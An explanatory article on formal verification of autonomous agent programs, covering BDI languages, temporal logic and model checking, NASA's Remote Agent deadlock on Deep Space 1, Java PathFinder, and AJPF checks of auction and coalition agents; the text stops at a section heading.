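# Formal verification and assurance of autonomous agent programs

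## Agent programs and the ways of checking them

Formal verification means proving or disproving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. In work on autonomous systems such as spacecraft, drones and mobile robots, much of the effort has gone into the part of the software that decides what the machine does next. An agent program makes those decisions explicitly, in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher's textbook on the approach, treats being able to verify this decision-making as important to making such systems safe and reliable.

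An agent program rarely runs a machine alone. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design in detail. A control system handles the fast loops between sensors and motors, and the agent program makes the slower, discrete choices about which goals to pursue and how. Software between the two layers turns measurements into simple facts, so a range reading of 40 centimetres might reach the agent only as "obstacle". This translation makes verification much easier. A robot's physical motion passes through infinitely many states, but an agent program that receives a handful of yes/no facts has far fewer possible situations, and a computer can often search all of them.

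The main alternative to an explicit program is a learned policy, a mapping from observations to actions that comes from training and exists only as numerical weights. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a compromise, because explicit programs are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components typically scale better.

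### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most agent programs in the verification literature follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which uses these psychological words as technical labels. A belief is a stored item of information about the world. It may be wrong or out of date, and it can be as simple as a variable or a database entry. A desire, or goal, is an objective. An intention is a course of action the program has committed to.

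Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used the example of air traffic management to explain why a program might need beliefs, goals and intentions. A system that schedules landings needs beliefs to store information about the wind, because no single measurement covers the whole wind field. It needs goals to record what it has to accomplish. If it recalculates the landing sequence after every change in the wind, it may spend its time calculating when it should be issuing instructions. If it carries out the first sequence regardless, it may follow a schedule that has become impossible. Storing the chosen sequence as an intention lets the program keep to its choice and reconsider only after a significant change. In OASIS, the system they describe, which was then on trial at Sydney airport, the scheduling agent kept its sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or until it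 no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its assigned time.

Programmers write the plans in advance. Gwendolen, a BDI language whose designers intended its programs for verification, gives each plan the form *trigger : {guard} ← body*. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, offers this example:

`+!goto(Room) : {upstairs(Room)} ← +!goto(stairs); +!goto(Room)`

The symbol `+!` marks the adoption of a goal. The trigger is the event that makes the agent consider the plan, here the new goal of reaching a room. The guard is a condition on the agent's current state, in this case that the room is upstairs. The body lists what to do, which is to reach the stairs and then the room.

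A BDI program runs in a cycle of sensing, reasoning and acting. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the interpreter (the software that runs the agent program) reads the queue of recent events, lists the available options, selects some of them and adds them to the intentions. It then executes the next action, collects any new events, discards goals that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts again. Gwendolen divides its cycle into six stages. When several plans fit the same situation during the planning stages, Gwendolen by default takes the first of them in the order the programmer listed them. The order of the plans therefore affects the program's behaviour, and someone who reads the plans one at a time can't see a mistake in that order.

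### A robot with two plans

Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, illustrates the point with a robot that follows a path and should stop for obstacles. Its sensors supply two possible facts, "obstacle" and "path". In Gwendolen's notation its program could read:

`+!move : {B obstacle} ← stop`
`+!move : {B path} ← follow_path`

B means "the agent believes". The requirement is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. Two yes/no inputs give four combinations, and the robot's choice in each depends on which plan comes first.

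| What the agent believes | Choice with the stop plan first | Choice with the path plan first |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle, no path | Stop | Stop |
| Path, no obstacle | Follow the path | Follow the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stop | Follow the path (error) |

A tester might write one test for each plan, with an obstacle in front of the robot in the first and a clear path in the second. Both tests pass under either ordering of the plans, as does a third test in an empty room. Only the fourth combination, a path with an obstacle on it, exposes the fault. Dennis reports that wrong priorities when several things happen at once are typical of the errors the method finds.

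A careful tester would try all four combinations here. Mechanical checking is more useful when inputs arrive one after another and the program carries beliefs and intentions from each step to the next, because there are soon more cases than a person would think to list.

The requirement concerns what the agent believes, so if the camera misses a glass door, the robot may drive into it without violating the requirement.

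### Stating requirements over time

A robot acts over time, so a useful requirement has to refer to more than one moment. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that do this. The two most important are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The formula □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment.

With these operators one can state two broad classes of requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Let *obstacle* stand for "the agent believes there is an obstacle" and *follow* for "the agent chooses to follow the path". Then

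□ ¬(obstacle ∧ follow)

requires that the agent never makes that choice while it holds that belief. A liveness property requires that something good does happen. With *stop* standing for "the agent chooses to stop",

□ (obstacle → ◇ stop)

requires that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it chooses to stop at that moment or later. "Eventually" sets no deadline. A robot that stopped an hour after detecting the obstacle would satisfy this formula, so a requirement about reaction time needs a logic that can also measure time.

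A finite recording that contains the bad event is enough to show a breach of a safety property. No finite recording alone can show a breach of the liveness property above, because the robot might still stop after the recording ends. Showing that breach requires an argument that the robot will never stop.

### How a model checker works

Model checking automatically searches all the behaviours of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis and a colleague in France, developed it independently in the early 1980s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) contrast it with the earlier practice of constructing proofs by hand.

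Fisher and Dennis's tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy* explains a checker's procedure using a very small program. The program sets x to 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random. It then adds one if x is below 2 or subtracts one if x is above 2, repeating this until x is 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2).

1. It builds the states that the program can reach and the steps between them. Here there are four possible runs: 2 alone; 1 then 2; 3 then 2; and 4, 3, 2.
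2. It negates the property. The opposite of "x is eventually 2" is □(x ≠ 2), "x is never 2". The checker converts this formula into an automaton, a small abstract machine that accepts exactly the bad runs.
3. It searches for a run of the program that the automaton also accepts. Many checkers do this "on the fly": they advance the program and the automaton together, and at the end of each branch they return to the last choice and try another.
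4. It reports the result. In this example no run is both possible and bad, so the property holds for every run. When such a run does exist, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

If the programmer had forgotten the instruction to subtract, a run that began at 3 would stay at 3. The checker would detect that the run had returned to an earlier state without reaching x = 2 on the way. Because the program could repeat that loop forever, the loop violates "eventually", and so a finite search can settle a question about infinite runs. The counterexample would be a run that starts at 3 and remains there. For the robot with its plans in the wrong order, it would be a single step in which the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, and chooses the path. Clarke and colleagues consider counterexamples so useful in debugging that, they observe, some people use model checking only to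 find them.

Model checking searches a model of the software, which may differ from the software itself. Program model checking avoids this problem by running the program's own code through all its possible executions, but it is slower. Fisher and Dennis say that verification takes minutes or hours with AJPF, a program model checker for BDI programs, and seconds with tools that work on separate models.

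### State explosion

The main obstacle to exhaustive search is the number of cases. With n independent yes/no inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations at each step. Two inputs give 4 combinations, ten give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576. The total also multiplies with each step. Four inputs allow 16 combinations at one step and 16⁵, or 1,048,576, sequences over five steps.

When two sequences lead to the same state, a model checker continues from that state only once. For the form of temporal logic used here, the running time grows in proportion to the number of states and exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually tolerable because formulas are short. But a system of n components with m states each may have mⁿ states, so six robots with ten states each can reach a million. Clarke and colleagues say that plain enumeration can handle about a million states. Larger systems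 need compact ways of representing whole sets of states, or abstraction, which leaves out details irrelevant to the property.

Another remedy is to make assumptions about the agent's world. Dennis describes a cruise-control agent with four inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. If the driver never presses both pedals at once, 12 of the 16 combinations remain. Checking one property with all 16 combinations allowed took 4,906 states and about 32 minutes. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe reduced this to 1,677 states and a little over 8 minutes.

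The saving comes from restricting the drivers' behaviour, so the result now covers only drivers who behave in that way. The unrestricted version is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real world can do, within the inputs represented, and usually more. A property that holds for every run in such a model also holds in the situations that really occur. A violation is harder to interpret, since it may depend on a combination of inputs that could never arise.

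### Proof, probability, monitoring and simulation

Deductive verification proves a property from axioms and rules of inference, either by hand or with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. A proof can cover infinitely many states, which exhaustive enumeration cannot. Proofs are also laborious. Clarke and colleagues recall that a short program might require a long proof and that manual proof did not scale well to large programs. A failed proof attempt is less informative than a counterexample, because the fault may lie in the program or in the attempt.

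Probabilistic model checking applies to models whose transitions have probabilities, and its result is a number, such as the chance that a robot reaches the end of its path before its battery runs out. The calculation covers every possible run of the model, including unlikely ones. The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, which often come from estimates or limited experiments.

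A runtime monitor compares a running system's events with a formal specification and reports or reacts to violations. It needs no model of everything that might happen, so it can work where the environment is too complex to describe in advance, but it provides assurance only about the run it observes. It can detect a breach of a safety property as soon as it occurs, which may be too late to prevent harm unless the system has a safe response ready. A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind an earlier verification still hold. Dennis proposes this for the cruise control, where the monitor would signal that the verified result no longer applies if a driver pressed both pedals.

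Simulation testing runs the software, often the whole system, in an artificial world with moving objects, imperfect sensors and simulated people. It can include physical detail that a model checker would have to leave out, and it often reveals problems in the connections between components. However, each test examines only one run, and a thousand successful runs do not guarantee that the next will succeed. Engineers decide where to test further using coverage measures, which record how much of the code, the requirements or the space of situations the tests have exercised.

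In practice, these methods are used for different parts of the work. Fisher and Dennis recommend testing for the control system, formal verification for the agent program, and simulation of the complete system to give its developers confidence. Farrell and colleagues consider combining results from different techniques an open problem, partly because it is hard to be sure that two techniques have verified the same property.

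### Verification and validation

When engineers apply any of these methods to a stated requirement, they are doing verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Fisher and Dennis raise this issue in their tutorial, where they list "Have we asked all the right questions?" among the field's open issues.

The robot on the path shows how easily a specification can omit a necessary requirement. If its two plans were replaced with one that stops the robot in every situation, the program would still satisfy both formulas. It would satisfy the safety formula because the robot never follows the path while it believes there is an obstacle, and the liveness formula because the robot always chooses to stop. A model checker would correctly report success even though the robot never moves. A further requirement, for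 example that the robot follows the path when it believes there is a path and no obstacle, would fix this, but someone has to notice the omission first.

Many requirements are difficult to state precisely. Farrell and colleagues say it is difficult even to define properties such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" or politely letting people pass when that is culturally appropriate. Simulation and physical trials help because people watching a robot at work can object to behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid.

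## NASA's Remote Agent: an error found on the ground and repeated in space

In May 1999 a program called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched the previous October to test new spacecraft technology. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the program so that operators could send a spacecraft goals instead of detailed lists of timed commands. One of its goals on this flight was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Like a BDI program, the Remote Agent worked from explicit goals and plans, though its programmers did not use a BDI language. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) puts the total development cost at $8 million.

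The program had three main components. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, using a model of the spacecraft that included constraints, such as the need to point the camera at an asteroid before photographing it. An executive carried out the schedule by breaking each task into commands, running several tasks at once and checking that the spacecraft stayed in the states those tasks required. A fault-diagnosis component, Livingstone, compared the commands with sensor readings to infer the condition of the equipment, and suggested ways to recover when something failed.

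The executive was especially hard to test because its tasks ran concurrently. A scheduler switches between such tasks, so their steps can interleave in many orders that the tester does not control. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a program that passes a test may later fail the same test, because the same inputs can lead to a different order of execution.

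### The 1997 study

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at Ames checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for concurrent processes. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The executive was written in LISP, but SPIN takes models written in PROMELA, a small language for describing processes that share variables and exchange messages. The researchers therefore wrote a PROMELA model by hand, reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines. They kept the operations on one data structure (the lock table) and left out most other details. They also limited the number of tasks to keep the search small.

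The lock table prevented conflicts, such as one task turning a camera on while another turned it off. A task had to lock a condition it needed in the table before bringing it about. A separate database recorded which conditions actually held. If a locked condition stopped holding, a background process called the daemon was supposed to detect the mismatch and interrupt the tasks that depended on that condition.

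The researchers checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second has the same form as the robot's liveness requirement:

□ (broken → ◇ informed)

Here *broken* means that a locked condition no longer holds, and *informed* means that every task relying on it has received notice and stopped.

Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Verification took about one more week, with individual runs typically taking 0.5 to 20 seconds for between 3,000 and 200,000 states. The work found five errors. One violated the lock-release property, three violated the second property, and the last was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. According to Pecheur, the executive's developers considered four of the five important and believed ordinary testing would not have found them.

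In the lock-release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such interruptions, but not the release itself.

### How the daemon missed an event

One of the three violations of the second property matters most for what happened later. The daemon spent most of its time asleep, meaning that it was suspended until a change to the lock table or the database woke it. A change that occurred while it was already running could not wake it, so the programmers added counters that went up by one with every change. The daemon consulted them before going back to sleep. In simplified form, its loop was:

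```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
    if the event count has not changed:
        wait for the next event
    otherwise:
        record the new count
```

SPIN's counterexample ran as follows.

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no mismatch.
2. It tests the event count, which has not changed, so its next instruction is to wait.
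3. Before the daemon executes that instruction, a locked condition fails on board. The event count goes up, but the signal has no effect because the daemon is not yet asleep.
4. The daemon resumes where it left off. It does not repeat the test, and it goes to sleep.

The daemon now does not detect the mismatch until a later event wakes it. If none does, the affected tasks never stop, and the property fails. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first.

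The researchers suggested placing the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. An event could then arrive only before the test, when it would change the count, or after the daemon had gone to sleep, when its signal would wake the daemon.

A test reveals this error only if an event occurs in the brief gap between two instructions. The model checker SPIN can find it however brief the gap is, because SPIN tries every possible interleaving.

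### The failure in flight

The Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 at 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999 for a two-day experiment. At about 7 am on Tuesday, controllers noticed that it had not shut off the ion engine as expected. The program's executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the rest of the program and the spacecraft were working normally. The team collected diagnostic data and ended the experiment. By then, the Remote Agent had met an estimated 70 per cent of its objectives.

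By late afternoon the team had traced the problem to a missing critical section in the executive. The error had the same pattern as the 1997 one but was in a different part of the code. A thread (one of several sequences of instructions running concurrently) tested an event count and then waited, and the event arrived between the two steps. The consequences were worse this time because the second thread could proceed only after a signal from the first, so each ended up waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed had not revealed the error. Bernard and colleagues add that the two threads had raced thousands of times on the ground platforms without deadlocking.

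The team wrote a patch and designed a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives, testing both overnight. The mission's managers accepted the new experiment but declined to send the patch to the spacecraft, because they considered it insufficiently tested and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours. Changes had already been restricted in this way. From January 1999 a review board examined every proposed change to the Remote Agent and rejected 18 of 66, because each change required repeating tests and the time left for testing was shrinking. The managers also had a safeguard, since a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely. The unpatched program ran on Friday and met the remaining objectives, despite an unrelated fault that caused it to miss a message.

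### A weekend search for the error

The Ames verification group had offered to help, and on Friday morning the Remote Agent team sent it the executive's source code without saying where the error was. The group decided to spend the weekend testing whether its tools could have caught the error before the flight. It called this a "clean room" experiment because its members would have no contact with the people who had debugged the program.

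Half of the group read the code and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday they gave those lines to the other half without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second half had written a small model in Java. The Java PathFinder tool translated the model into PROMELA, and SPIN reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

The group already knew that an error existed and that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both halves of the group also recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* gives the size of the affected subsystem as 10,000 lines of LISP, far more than the group modelled. The weekend's work is therefore good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm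 a suspicion about a short piece of code, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the error without knowing that there was one.

### Why the first study did not prevent the failure

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 study did not prevent the deadlock. First, the study was meant to evaluate the verification technology, and the researchers had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. Second, the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. The repair suggested in 1997 applied to the daemon, and nothing in the development process ensured that new code would avoid the same mistake.

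Even for the code it covered, the study could not rule out remaining errors. SPIN searched the model exhaustively, but the researchers had used their judgement to simplify the LISP code into that model. They never proved that the model preserved every error in the program, and they acknowledge that they may have left some out. All the errors they found in the model were also present in the LISP code.

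Bernard and colleagues had concentrated their formal testing on the Remote Agent's descriptions of the spacecraft, and had tested the general-purpose software underneath only as a by-product. They therefore recommend using formal methods on the logic of that software, particularly where it is concurrent. This is expensive, but they argue that the cost can be spread across the many missions that can use the same software.

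### From hand translation to Java PathFinder

Because writing the PROMELA model had taken much longer than checking it, the Ames group set out to automate the translation. The group chose Java as the source language, partly because Java had standardised support for concurrency. The first Java PathFinder, which took eight months to develop, converted a large subset of Java into PROMELA. It could not read LISP, so during the weekend experiment the group still had to rewrite the suspicious code by hand.

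Automatic translation still required abstraction, because the Remote Agent's event counters could grow without limit, which would have given the model infinitely many states. For the weekend experiment, the researchers made the counter return to zero after every third event. This was another unproved simplification, since three new events would look the same as none. A later tool replaced the counters with yes/no facts, such as whether the thread's recorded count equalled the current one. It used an automated prover to work out how each instruction changed these facts, and where the outcome was uncertain, the model checker tried both values. The resulting model over-approximated the program, so checking it would not miss real errors.

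The second version of Java PathFinder, which researchers later extended into AJPF, no longer used PROMELA. It was a program model checker that ran compiled Java programs on its own virtual machine, the software layer that executes Java. Lowry reports that this tool and the abstraction and analysis methods that accompanied it increased the amount of code one person could analyse in a day from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002.

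### Checking the diagnosis models

Livingstone was easier to translate than the executive. Its general reasoning software stays the same across spacecraft, while engineers write a new model of the equipment for each application. This model lists the normal and faulty modes of every component, using simple values such as low, nominal and high instead of continuous measurements. The model is already finite and abstract, so a program can convert it for a model checker without further simplification.

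Researchers at Ames and Carnegie Mellon University built a translator that converts Livingstone models into the notation of SMV, a model checker that handles whole sets of states at once. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* explains that the tool also translates engineers' requirements into SMV's notation and counterexamples back into Livingstone's. An engineer could check, for example, whether the temperature is always high when a heater is on. The translator also has ready-made checks for common mistakes, such as two rules that would put a component into different modes at the same time.

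Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. SMV checked an early version with 10¹⁷ states in less than a minute, and an improved version of SMV checked a later one with about 10⁵⁵ states in minutes. Both models were far larger than the one in the executive study, which had 200,000 states, but they were unusually easy to check for their size because every state could be reached within three steps. The engineer in charge still found the tool hard to learn, and its counterexamples listed the states leading to a violation without indicating which detail had caused it.

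Livingstone can misdiagnose a fault even when its model is correct, because its search may miss the right explanation or the sensors may supply too little information. To test for the first problem, the Ames researchers built Livingstone PathFinder, which runs the real diagnosis program on simulated equipment, tries many combinations of commands and faults, and compares each diagnosis with the fault it introduced. To test for the second, they used a model checker to look for pairs of runs that no diagnosis program could tell apart, because the commands and sensor readings are identical even though only one run contains a given fault.

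Havelund, Groce and colleagues at JPL later applied automatic translation to planning models. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, they converted about 7,300 lines describing the operations of the Earth Observer 1 satellite into some 4,000 lines of PROMELA. They searched up to 2.5 billion states for a plan in which activities would read from and write to the data recorder at the same time, and found none. The search did not cover every state, and the translation omitted the durations of activities, so the result is not a proof.

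### SPIN on software for unmanned aircraft

Hand-written PROMELA models remain in use. *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) applies SPIN to ICAROUS, NASA software that helps unmanned aircraft avoid other traffic and stay within permitted airspace. Its decision module has a handler for each phase of flight and runs the highest-priority handler whose trigger conditions are true. The handler that should have started the flight plan after takeoff never ran by itself, and the developers had added separate code to start it.

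Humphrey and Muñoz modelled three components. SPIN found an endless loop after takeoff in which every trigger stayed false, because a handler required a variable to equal "flight" and no instruction ever set it. Correcting this exposed another fault, in which the handler kept restarting and resending the flight plan. After they fixed that, SPIN showed that the landing handler could take over before the flight-plan handler had carried out its closing steps. After a third correction, the model satisfied the properties that had failed.

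When Humphrey and Muñoz made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code, it passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The remaining test involved the component that monitors other traffic, which the model left out. Even at this scale, state explosion prevented SPIN from finishing its check of a formula that required the aircraft to reach all its waypoints in order. The version of ICAROUS they modelled runs in a single thread, so it could not contain the kind of race that stopped the Remote Agent. Humphrey and Muñoz plan to model the version that flies on board aircraft, where components run concurrently and timing differences occasionally cause tests to fail.

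## Auction agents: model checking the source code of BDI programs

The researchers who modelled the Remote Agent and ICAROUS had to decide which parts of the code to keep. Modelling a BDI program takes less judgement because its beliefs, goals and plans are already stored in a few well-defined structures that software can translate or run directly. In the early 2000s, researchers at Liverpool, Durham and NASA Ames began building tools to check such programs automatically. They tried the tools on small problems such as auctions and task sharing, which are easy to state but involve several agents exchanging messages in an unpredictable order.

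### AgentSpeak(F): translating the program

AgentSpeak, which Rao proposed in 1996, is one of the best-known BDI languages. Its agents can accumulate any number of beliefs, messages and unfinished plans, so a program may have infinitely many states. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues therefore use AgentSpeak(F), a finite version in which the user sets a maximum for each of these quantities. If an agent exceeds a maximum during the search, the check stops with an error instead of silently skipping the behaviour beyond that limit. AgentSpeak(F) also bans nested terms, so an agent can hold the belief `pos(r2,2,2)` but not one whose arguments have arguments of their own.

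A translator turns the program into PROMELA, the input language of SPIN. It replaces names with numbers, because PROMELA has no strings, and uses message channels as lists of beliefs, events and intentions. Each agent then repeats four steps, in which it reads a message, updates its beliefs from what it perceives, finds a plan for one event, and executes one instruction from an intention. SPIN treats each step as indivisible and tries every possible interleaving of different agents' steps. The user still has to write the environment by hand.

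A second translator produces Java for Java PathFinder (JPF), the program model checker that came out of the Remote Agent work. Java's data structures can grow as needed, so most of the fixed limits are unnecessary, but JPF is much slower than SPIN.

Bordini and colleagues tested both translations on two robots clearing rubbish from a grid of 25 squares. The first robot searches the grid and carries whatever it finds to the second, which burns it. The checks exposed a plan with a missing guard, which made the first robot behave inconsistently if it passed more rubbish while making a delivery. They also exposed a faulty requirement:

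□ (the first robot believes there is rubbish here → ◇ there is rubbish at the second robot's square)

This plausible specification fails if the first robot has just delivered the last piece of rubbish and the second robot burns it before the first has updated its beliefs. The first robot then still believes there is rubbish where it stands, but no rubbish will ever appear at that square again. The program was behaving as intended, and the researchers had written the wrong specification.

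For one of the requirements that held, SPIN searched 333,413 states in 66 seconds. JPF searched 236,946 states and took almost 19 hours.

### One library for many languages

Each BDI language other than AgentSpeak would have needed its own translator, and the models that the AgentSpeak translators generated were very hard to understand. The group therefore decided to build interpreters that a model checker could run, instead of translating programs into the model checker's language.

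*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes this design in full. The design is built on the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a library of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, with ready-made rules for operations such as adding a belief or selecting a plan. To support a language, a programmer arranges these rules into that language's reasoning cycle and writes new rules where the language differs. An interpreter for SAAPL, a small agent language, took about a week to write and debug. One for GOAL, a language in which goals describe the situation an agent wants to bring about, took about two weeks. Because the interpreters share the same structures, the group could also check a system that combined agents in three different languages.

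Gwendolen began as a by-product of designing the AIL. It is based on AgentSpeak and has two kinds of goal. An achievement goal names a fact, and the agent keeps the goal until it believes that fact. A perform goal stands for a series of things to do and ends when the agent has done them.

### An auction in Gwendolen

In the simplest auction, each bidder sends one bid to an auctioneer, which tells the winner that it has won. With the notation for messages simplified and some variables renamed, the program of a bidder called `ag2` has this plan:

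`+!bid : {B my_name(Name), not sent(ag1, bid(100, Name))} ← send(ag1, bid(100, Name))`

When the agent has the goal of bidding and has not yet sent its bid, it sends a bid of 100 to `ag1`, the auctioneer. The auctioneer's main plan is:

`+bid(Amount, Bidder) : {B bid(First, ag2), B bid(Second, ag3), B bid(Third, ag4), B bid(200, Winner)} ← send(Winner, win)`

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The arrival of a bid triggers the plan, and the guard requires that all three bidders have bid and that some agent, `Winner`, has bid 200. The auctioneer then tells that agent it has won.

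This auctioneer never compares the bids. In *Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust*, Webster, Dennis and Fisher (2009) simplified the program by assuming bids of 100, 150 and 200. A successful check therefore covers every order in which the agents can act and the messages can arrive, but only one set of bids.

### How AJPF checks the program

AJPF extends JPF so that it can check programs running on AIL interpreters. A check proceeds as follows.

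1. AJPF loads the agents into their interpreter and runs the interpreter on JPF's virtual machine. The user supplies the environment as another piece of Java code.
2. AJPF builds the automaton for the negated property, which accepts only bad runs.
3. One agent completes a full reasoning cycle. AJPF tests which of the beliefs, goals and other facts in the property are now true, and the automaton advances accordingly.
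4. Where several things could happen next, such as either of two bidders taking a turn, JPF explores each option in turn.
5. AJPF abandons a branch once the automaton has no way to continue, because nothing that happens later on that branch could break the property. If the run enters a loop that the automaton accepts, or ends while the automaton is accepting, AJPF reports a counterexample.

The interpreter's designer chooses the points at which AJPF examines the agents, and this choice greatly affects how much computation checking takes. Within one reasoning cycle, the Java code passes through thousands of intermediate states that have no meaning at the level of beliefs and plans. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, compares JPF with AJPF on a single agent that had to pick up an object. JPF visited 11,080 states in 7 minutes, while AJPF, which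 treats long stretches of the interpreter's code as single steps, visited 11 in 4 seconds.

Bordini and colleagues point out that this saving requires properties not to depend on changes within a cycle. If an agent adopted a false belief and dropped it before the cycle ended, AJPF could report that the agent never held that belief.

Interpreter designers also have to prevent one agent from monopolising the processor. JPF tries schedules in which a single agent runs forever and the others never run. On such a schedule, no bidder would come to believe it had won, and the property would fail for a reason unrelated to the auction. An AIL interpreter therefore puts an agent to sleep when it has nothing left to do.

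### The property language

AJPF's property language adds five agent operators to temporal logic. Its grammar, with *ag* for an agent and *f* for a simple fact, is:

φ ::= B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | A(ag, f) | P(f) | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | The agent believes f |
| G(ag, f) | The agent has the goal of making f true |
| I(ag, f) | The agent has that goal and has selected a plan for it |
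| A(ag, f) | The last action to change the environment was f, and this agent performed it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment, where agents can perceive it |
| φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some point, and φ holds until then |
| φ R ψ | ψ holds up to and including the moment when φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does |

"Eventually" and "always" follow from these, since ◇φ is *true* U φ and □φ is ¬◇¬φ. The language has no operator for "at the next step", partly because it is unclear what should count as one step of a BDI program. It also doesn't allow one agent operator inside another, so it cannot express what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

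For the simple auction, in which `ag3` bids 200, Webster and colleagues checked the property

◇ B(ag3, win)

Whatever order the agents take their turns in, agent 3 eventually believes that it has won. Because the bidders believe whatever they are told, checking this property amounts to checking that the auctioneer's message always reaches agent 3.

An auctioneer that told every bidder they had won would satisfy the same property. Ruling this out requires further properties, such as □¬B(ag2, win). A program listing from Dennis and colleagues shows how easily a mistake can survive this kind of check. In this later version of the auction, the auctioneer does compare bids, but its plan for a win by agent 4 records agent 3's bid as the winning amount, even though it announces the right winner. A losing bidder forms a coalition with another agent, and the property requires only that the losing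 bidder eventually believes it has won. The coalition bids 300, which is enough to win with either amount on record, so the property holds whether the mistake was in the program that AJPF ran or only in the printed listing.

### States and hours

Webster and colleagues made the auction more complicated in stages. They first let two bidders pool their money from the start, and then let an agent look for a partner only after losing a round. In later versions, the agent approached only partners it trusted.

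| Version of the auction | Bidders | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple auction | 2 | 44 | 55 s |
| Simple auction | 3 | 265 | 6 min 58 s |
| Simple auction | 4 | 1,706 | 1 h 6 min |
| Coalition from the start | 3 | 575 | 6 min 35 s |
| Coalition from the start | 4 | 4,571 | 1 h 54 min |
| One coalition after a loss | 4 | 2,496 | 53 min |
| Two coalitions after a loss | 4 | 6,728 | 2 h 17 min |
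| Coalition with a trusted partner | 4 | 2,065 | 26 min |

In the simple auction, each extra bidder multiplied the number of states by about six. Checking time grew faster than that, because the average time per state also rose, from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds. At that rate, an auction with ten bidders would have roughly 100 million states and take years to check.

In the most elaborate version, an agent stops trusting a partner if their coalition loses. The agent bids 100 against a rival's 200, and it trusts two others, which bid 25 and 150. If it first approaches the one that bids 150, their combined bid of 250 wins. If it first approaches the one that bids 25, they lose with 125, and the agent withdraws its trust and turns to the other. AJPF confirmed that in both cases the agent eventually believes it has won. Webster and colleagues report that the check took about 20 minutes and used 22 MB of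 memory on a Windows XP computer with 2 GB.

Dennis and colleagues found the same exponential growth in the contract net, a standard method for sharing out work among agents. A manager that cannot do a task asks other agents in turn whether they can, and in this version it gives the task to the first that volunteers. They checked that the manager eventually believes all its goals are achieved, with up to six agents and one or two tasks.

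The number of states also depended on the form of the property. With three agents bidding for one task, it took 79 states to check that some agent eventually has the task as a goal, and 281 to check that whenever a given agent has the task as a goal, it eventually performs the task.

### Why each state takes so long

These state counts are tiny for model checking. SPIN processed about 5,000 states per second in the robot example, whereas AJPF took a second or two per state in the auction.

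The delay comes from the layers of software beneath the agent program. A Gwendolen plan runs on an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter runs on JPF's virtual machine, which is a Java program running on the computer's ordinary virtual machine. A single agent step may require many thousands of Java instructions, and JPF executes each one slowly because it must be able to return to earlier states. In the example of the agent picking up an object, AJPF executed about a million instructions to visit 11 states.

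Dennis and colleagues also rewrote the rubbish-collecting robots in Gwendolen and checked the property that had taken SPIN 66 seconds. AJPF needed only 23,655 states but took 9 hours. The earlier Java translation had taken twice as long, which suggests that supporting many languages had not made checking slower, but the comparison is rough because JPF had changed in the meantime.

### Exporting the state space

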